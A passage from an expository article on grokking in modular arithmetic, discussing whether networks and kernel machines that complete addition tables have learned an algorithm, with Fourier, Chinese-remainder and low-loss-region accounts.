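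Changes to the architecture had similarly large effects. Kikuchi and colleagues found that, for eight numbers modulo 97, the accuracy of the method with zeros fell from 74.9% to 1.2% when they left out the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output.

The encoding matters at least as much. For the largest sums, both groups represented each number t as the point at angle 2πt/q on a circle, so their networks started with the arrangement that a network with one-hot inputs has to learn from the table. Kikuchi and colleagues also tried their method with a separate symbol for each number. With a million sums of sixteen numbers modulo 257, the method got 21.7% of the test answers exactly right using symbols and 99.4% using angles.

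## Whether completing the table is algorithmic generalization

A network that correctly fills in every held-out cell of an addition table has generalized in at least one sense. Many researchers go further and say it has learned an algorithm. For example, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, learned modular addition from images instead of symbols. The paper calls the model's late success on held-out sums "algorithmic generalization". Whether that description is right depends on what "generalization" means and on how the network produces its answers.

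### Four meanings of "it generalizes"

Saying that a network generalizes can mean that it is correct on unseen cells drawn in the same way as its training cells. It can also mean that the network is correct on operands or regions that the experimenter withheld by rule, or on longer inputs, new moduli or new functions. Or it can mean that the network uses the same computation for every cell, which is a claim about its method rather than its accuracy.

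For each of these claims, a simple method could do well on at least one common test:

| Claim | Test | Simple method that could do well |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on similar unseen cells | Random split with 97% of the table in training | Copying answers from mirror cells |
| Correct on similar unseen cells | Random split that keeps mirror pairs together | Solving linear equations for a relabelled addition table |
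| Correct on withheld operands or regions | One row withheld | Copying answers from mirror cells |
| Correct on withheld operands or regions | A 49 × 49 block withheld at p = 97 | Finding the only Latin square that fits |
| Correct on withheld operands or regions | Whole numbers withheld, written in digits | A stored list of 200 digit rules |
| Correct on longer inputs | Longer numbers, modulus 100 | Ignoring the extra digits |
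| Correct on new functions | Unseen functions ax + by | Ratio matching, for about 65% of inputs |
| Correct on new moduli | Sequences with an unseen modulus | Copying, if the sequences repeat |
| One computation for all cells | Any test of accuracy on the table | A complete lookup table |

No split can show that a network uses a single computation, because a complete lookup table would also get every cell right. The evidence has to come from inside the network, ideally from altering parts of it and checking how its answers change.

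A network can also contain much of a mechanism and still fail the accuracy test. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes perceptrons that failed to generalize because many of their training answers were wrong. Each hidden unit's response to each of the two operands forms a wave, and its effect on the outputs forms a third. Even in the failed networks, the shift of the output wave was largely the sum of the shifts of the two input waves, as adding angles requires. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has. That conclusion may be too strong for the failed networks, since waves with the right shifts aren't enough to produce right answers, but "memorization" is a poor description of those networks too.

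Millière and Buckner (2024) discuss the same gap between performance and competence in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They argue that inputs and outputs alone are not enough evidence of the mechanism that connects them. They add that a system can do well on a test without the ability the test was meant to measure, and that some errors don't prove the ability is missing.

### The case for an algorithm

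The argument for an algorithm starts with the many different tables that fit the training cells. By Bean's theorem, if there are fewer than ⌊p²/4⌋ training cells (2,352 at p = 97), at least one Latin square besides the correct table fits them. Networks trained on so few cells have still filled in every other cell correctly, so they must be doing more than storing their training answers.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with addition modulo 5. Suppose the training cells are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A list of these answers does not include 2 + 4, but the rule gives 1 for it. Both fit the training cells perfectly, but according to Zhao only the rule is "a computation that extends across the group".

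The next premise is that researchers have found such a rule in the weights. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies at p = 113. Each number has a sine and a cosine for each frequency, which makes ten coordinates, so 1,130 coordinates for the operands and another 1,130 for the answers can replace the table's 12,769 cells. All these coordinates can be calculated from the modulus and the five whole numbers that set the frequencies. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a similar transformer, trained on 60% of the same table, as moving from a "distributed lookup table" to a highly compressed model of addition. Only the description is compressed, since the network itself has many more weights than the table has cells.

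Zhao points out that the existence of a compact solution doesn't prove that training will find it. Different networks also seem to find different solutions, such as the Clock and the Pizza. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these are versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem.

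The Chinese remainder theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Thirteen numbers meet the first condition and seven meet the second, but only 10 meets both. The set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number is called a coset.

A prime modulus has no divisors besides 1 and itself, but placing the numbers on a circle still groups them. At p = 67 with frequency 11, adding 6 to a number moves it 66/67 of a full turn around the circle, so it lands next to where it started. This makes 0, 6, 12 and 18 neighbours. McCracken and colleagues call a group like this an approximate coset. A hidden unit that responds to one part of the circle narrows the answer to one approximate coset, and units on other circles narrow it to different ones.

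They also prove that few circles are enough. If a network chooses m frequencies at random and scores each answer by adding the m cosines, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ whenever

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a 90% chance that the margin is one-tenth of the highest possible score, this gives 6 frequencies at p = 113 and 13 at a modulus of one million.

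In experiments with perceptrons and transformers of one to four layers, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli. One exception was the perceptron with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer, which learned all the available frequencies. Adding a layer or a trained embedding sharply reduced the number, and the researchers don't know why. At modulus 66, networks preferred frequencies that sort the numbers into exact cosets.

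The common description is partly true by definition, because any run of neighbours on a circle counts as an approximate coset, so any hidden unit that follows a single wave will fit. Stronger evidence comes from McCracken and colleagues, who could replace the hidden units with fitted waves without lowering accuracy in most of the settings they tried. In the deeper layers of transformers, this required a mixture of two kinds of wave.

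The final premise, that the solution would work for any p, is true of the formula but not of the trained weights, which contain positions for only one modulus. With frequency 14, the number 1 lies at 44.6° when p = 113 and at 39.7° when p = 127. Switching from 113 to 127 would require moving every number except 0 on every circle.

### The case against

A lookup table with 12,769 entries could answer every problem that can be given to a network trained at p = 113. The network has no symbols for numbers above 112 and no input for changing the modulus. No finite table covers ordinary addition, however, so a method that keeps working on longer and longer numbers can't be a lookup table.

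One objection is that computer chips routinely use algorithms on finite sets of inputs. For example, an 8-bit adder that drops the last carry adds modulo 256. It has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a memory chip could store all the answers. The two devices would give the same answers, but only the adder computes each bit from two input bits and a carry.

An adder is easier to extend than the network's Fourier solution. Engineers can turn an 8-bit adder into a 9-bit one by adding another copy of the same stage. The Fourier solution can't be extended this way, because a new modulus changes all its angles. The network has learned more than a stored table, but its method is less general than column addition.

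Another objection is that, after a random split, the network only has to combine operands it already knows. But knowing the operands isn't enough, because Gu and colleagues' networks got almost none of the held-out cells right on random Latin squares.

That reply invites a harder objection, which is that success may show only that the learner prefers cyclic tables, meaning addition tables with the symbols renamed. How much work such a preference does can be estimated by counting the tables of order 97:

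| Kind of table | Number of tables |
|---|---|
| Any answer in any cell | about 10¹⁸⁷⁰⁰ |
| Latin squares | at least 10¹⁰⁵⁰⁰ |
| Relabelled addition | about 10⁴⁵⁰ |

The last figure comes from dividing (97!)³, the number of ways to rename the rows, columns and answers, by the 97² × 96 renamings that leave the table unchanged. Picking out one table from all possible tables takes about 18,700 decimal digits of information. If the learner considers only relabelled addition, the training cells have to supply just 450 of those digits, and the learner's preference for relabelled addition accounts for the rest.

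Still, every learner needs some preference, because the training cells alone don't determine the others. Choosing correctly among 10⁴⁵⁰ tables is also a substantial achievement. The preference isn't limited to cyclic tables, since Power and colleagues' networks also completed the table for combining permutations of five objects, where the order of the operands matters. The objection does change what the network deserves credit for. It may have been inclined towards tables of this kind from the start, and learned from the training cells how the symbols fit together in this particular one.

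### Grokking without a neural network

To judge whether grokking on modular addition shows that a network has discovered an algorithm, it helps to know whether other kinds of learner also grok. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* reported grokking in other models and explained the delay as a slow movement from complex solutions that fit the training data to simpler ones that also fit. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) later showed that a kernel method can grok modular arithmetic.

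A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input x with each training input x_i:

f(x) = Σ α_i · k(x, x_i).

Here k measures similarity, and the weights α_i make the predictions exactly right on the training data. According to Mallinar and colleagues, standard kernels don't generalize on this task. Unlike a standard kernel, their recursive feature machine improves its similarity measure as it goes. One version uses k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)², where M is a matrix that says which parts of the two inputs to compare. Each iteration has two steps:

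1. Fit the training cells exactly with the current M.
2. Measure how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in each part of the input, average this over the training cells, and use the square root of the resulting matrix as the new M.

The average in the second step is called the average gradient outer product. The method involves no gradient descent and no weight decay.

At the start, M is the identity matrix, so two cells are similar only if they share an operand in the same position. For a held-out cell, the machine can use only training cells from the same row or column, and in a Latin square none of those cells contains the correct answer. This helps explain why test accuracy begins near zero.

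In experiments at p = 61, training accuracy was 100% and training loss was zero at every iteration, because the machine solves for an exact fit each time. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight iterations and then rose sharply to 100%. Test loss was also flat at first, even when measured only on the output for the correct answer. Anyone who stopped at iteration 8 would have concluded that the machine had memorized the training data.

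Meanwhile, M had been changing steadily. The part of it that compares first operands with second operands was turning into a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. Each entry then depends only on the difference between two numbers modulo p. If c(d) is the entry for difference d, the similarity of cells (a, b) and (a′, b′) is the square of a sum that contains

c(a − b′) + c(a′ − b).

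The two differences are equal exactly when a + b = a′ + b′. For p = 5, the cells (3, 4) and (1, 1) both hold 2, and both differences are 2. The square is larger on average when the two terms are equal than when they are unrelated, so cells with the same answer tend to count as similar even if they share no operand.

The specific entries of the circulant matrix hardly matter. Mallinar and colleagues filled one column with random numbers and shifted it to make the others, and a standard kernel using these features did better than the recursive feature machine, which had to learn its own features. They conclude that learning the task requires only a generic circulant structure. But the matrix already gives the kernel the cyclic order of the numbers, which is most of what there is to learn about the table. The recursive feature machine has to find that order from the training cells. It does so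 for multiplication too, where the stripes in M appear only when the numbers are reordered by powers of 2.

Mallinar and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer on half of the table for p = 61 and found the same circulant blocks in its first-layer weights. They then reduced the training fraction to 17.5%, or about 650 cells. Networks with ordinary one-hot inputs didn't reach 100% test accuracy within 3,000 epochs, but networks with inputs transformed by a random circulant matrix reached it in several hundred epochs, with little delay.

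Whether the kernel machine appears to generalize also depends on the split. At p = 97, its final test accuracy rose steeply at a training fraction of about 25%, while its test loss fell gradually as the fraction increased.

Whether these results weaken the claim that a network has learned an algorithm depends on what that claim means. The kernel machine predicts by comparing each new cell with all its training cells, which doesn't sound like following a rule. If it can fill in the whole table that way, perfect held-out accuracy can't show that a learner has stopped relying on stored examples. But the kernel machine's similarity measure has come to reflect which cells have equal sums. With the squared kernel, multiplying out the formula also gives fixed coefficients in which the training cells no longer appear separately.

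Mallinar and colleagues take the second view and suggest that kernel machines and neural networks discover similar algorithms. In support, they prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features computes the same function as the Fourier method. The theorem assumes that the machine trains on the whole table and has a separate, hand-chosen matrix for each answer, so it doesn't describe the machine in their experiments. Its proof, written for subtraction, ends with a score for answer ℓ of

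f_ℓ(x) = x₁ᵀ Y_ℓ x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the vectors for the two operands, and Y_ℓ has a 1 in every cell with answer ℓ and a 0 everywhere else. This is also a complete lookup table in matrix form. When the Fourier method uses all the frequencies, it and the lookup table are the same function, so the theorem can't show which steps a learner carries out. The shared circulant features are better evidence of a common solution.

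Mallinar and colleagues argue that their experiments rule out any general explanation of grokking that depends on gradient descent, the size of a network's weights or the efficiency of its circuits, since their kernel machine has none of these. A bias toward small solutions may still play a part, because this kind of exact kernel fit produces the function with the smallest kernel norm among those that match the training data.

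The learners also do not find the lowest-dimensional rule. A single circle for each operand would be enough for the task, and the answer would then depend on only four combinations of the inputs. Both the kernel machine and the networks learned features that use many more. McCracken and colleagues note that single-frequency networks are possible but rare, because they score the correct answer only slightly above the closest wrong ones.

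### Other moduli and unfamiliar symbols

Someone who can add hours on a 12-hour clock knows how to add modulo 12, even if they have never added modulo 7. By that standard, a network can have learned an algorithm for addition modulo 113 even if it can't add with any other modulus.

The other side can reply that most people would cope if told the clock now had seven hours, because they understand what the 12 does in the calculation. The network trained on a single table can't show this understanding, since the modulus is not one of its inputs. Tao and colleagues' transformers handled an unseen modulus, but good results required training on hundreds of others. Using a new modulus is therefore a separate ability, and completing one table is no evidence for or against it.

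A similar defence applies to numbers that never occur in training. A network may have learned to add and still fail on the symbol 41, because nothing in its training showed which number 41 stands for. A mathematician asked to add 5 to an unfamiliar symbol would fail for the same reason.

This defence could excuse almost any failure, so it needs independent evidence. Millière and Buckner make the same point about blaming human errors on an outside limitation. An experimenter could look for such evidence by freezing all the trained weights except the vector for 41, then training that vector on a few cells from its row. In a Fourier solution, 41 + 0 = 41 already determines where 41 belongs on every circle, so a few cells should be enough to correct the rest of the row, whereas a network that had stored its answers separately would need most of the row.

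The naming defence is no help when a network fails on a withheld block, because every symbol in the block is familiar.

### Grokking as a sign of too little data

Tian and colleagues regard both grokking and memorization as warning signs that the training data are insufficient for the network. They reject the idea that grokking necessarily reveals a hidden ability.

Their argument is about low-loss regions, the sets of weights that give a low loss on particular cells. The training cells define one region and the held-out cells another, and a network in the overlap does well on both. Grokking happens when training first reaches a part of the training region outside the overlap and only later moves into it. If the two regions coincide, no choice of learning rate or weight decay can produce grokking. Adding training cells shrinks the training region, leaving fewer weight settings that fit the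 training cells but fail on the rest.

Tian and colleagues couldn't measure these regions directly. For addition modulo 97, they found paths between separately trained networks along which the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%. This suggests the low-loss region for the whole table is connected. Their evidence that the regions become better aligned as the table grows is less direct because it relies mainly on counting how many runs memorized or generalized at each table size.

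The account fits the general finding that more data shortens the delay. It less easily explains the results of Manning-Coe and colleagues, whose networks showed delays at a training fraction of 70% when their starting weights were large. Tian and colleagues treat starting weights as a secondary cause, which can delay generalization only if the regions are already misaligned.

A shortage of data could explain why a network memorizes first, but not what it has learned by the end, which could still be a Fourier solution. The explanation does weaken the argument that a sudden, late rise in accuracy suggests the network has discovered an algorithm. In both Nanda and colleagues' network and the kernel machine, the solution had been forming well before that rise.
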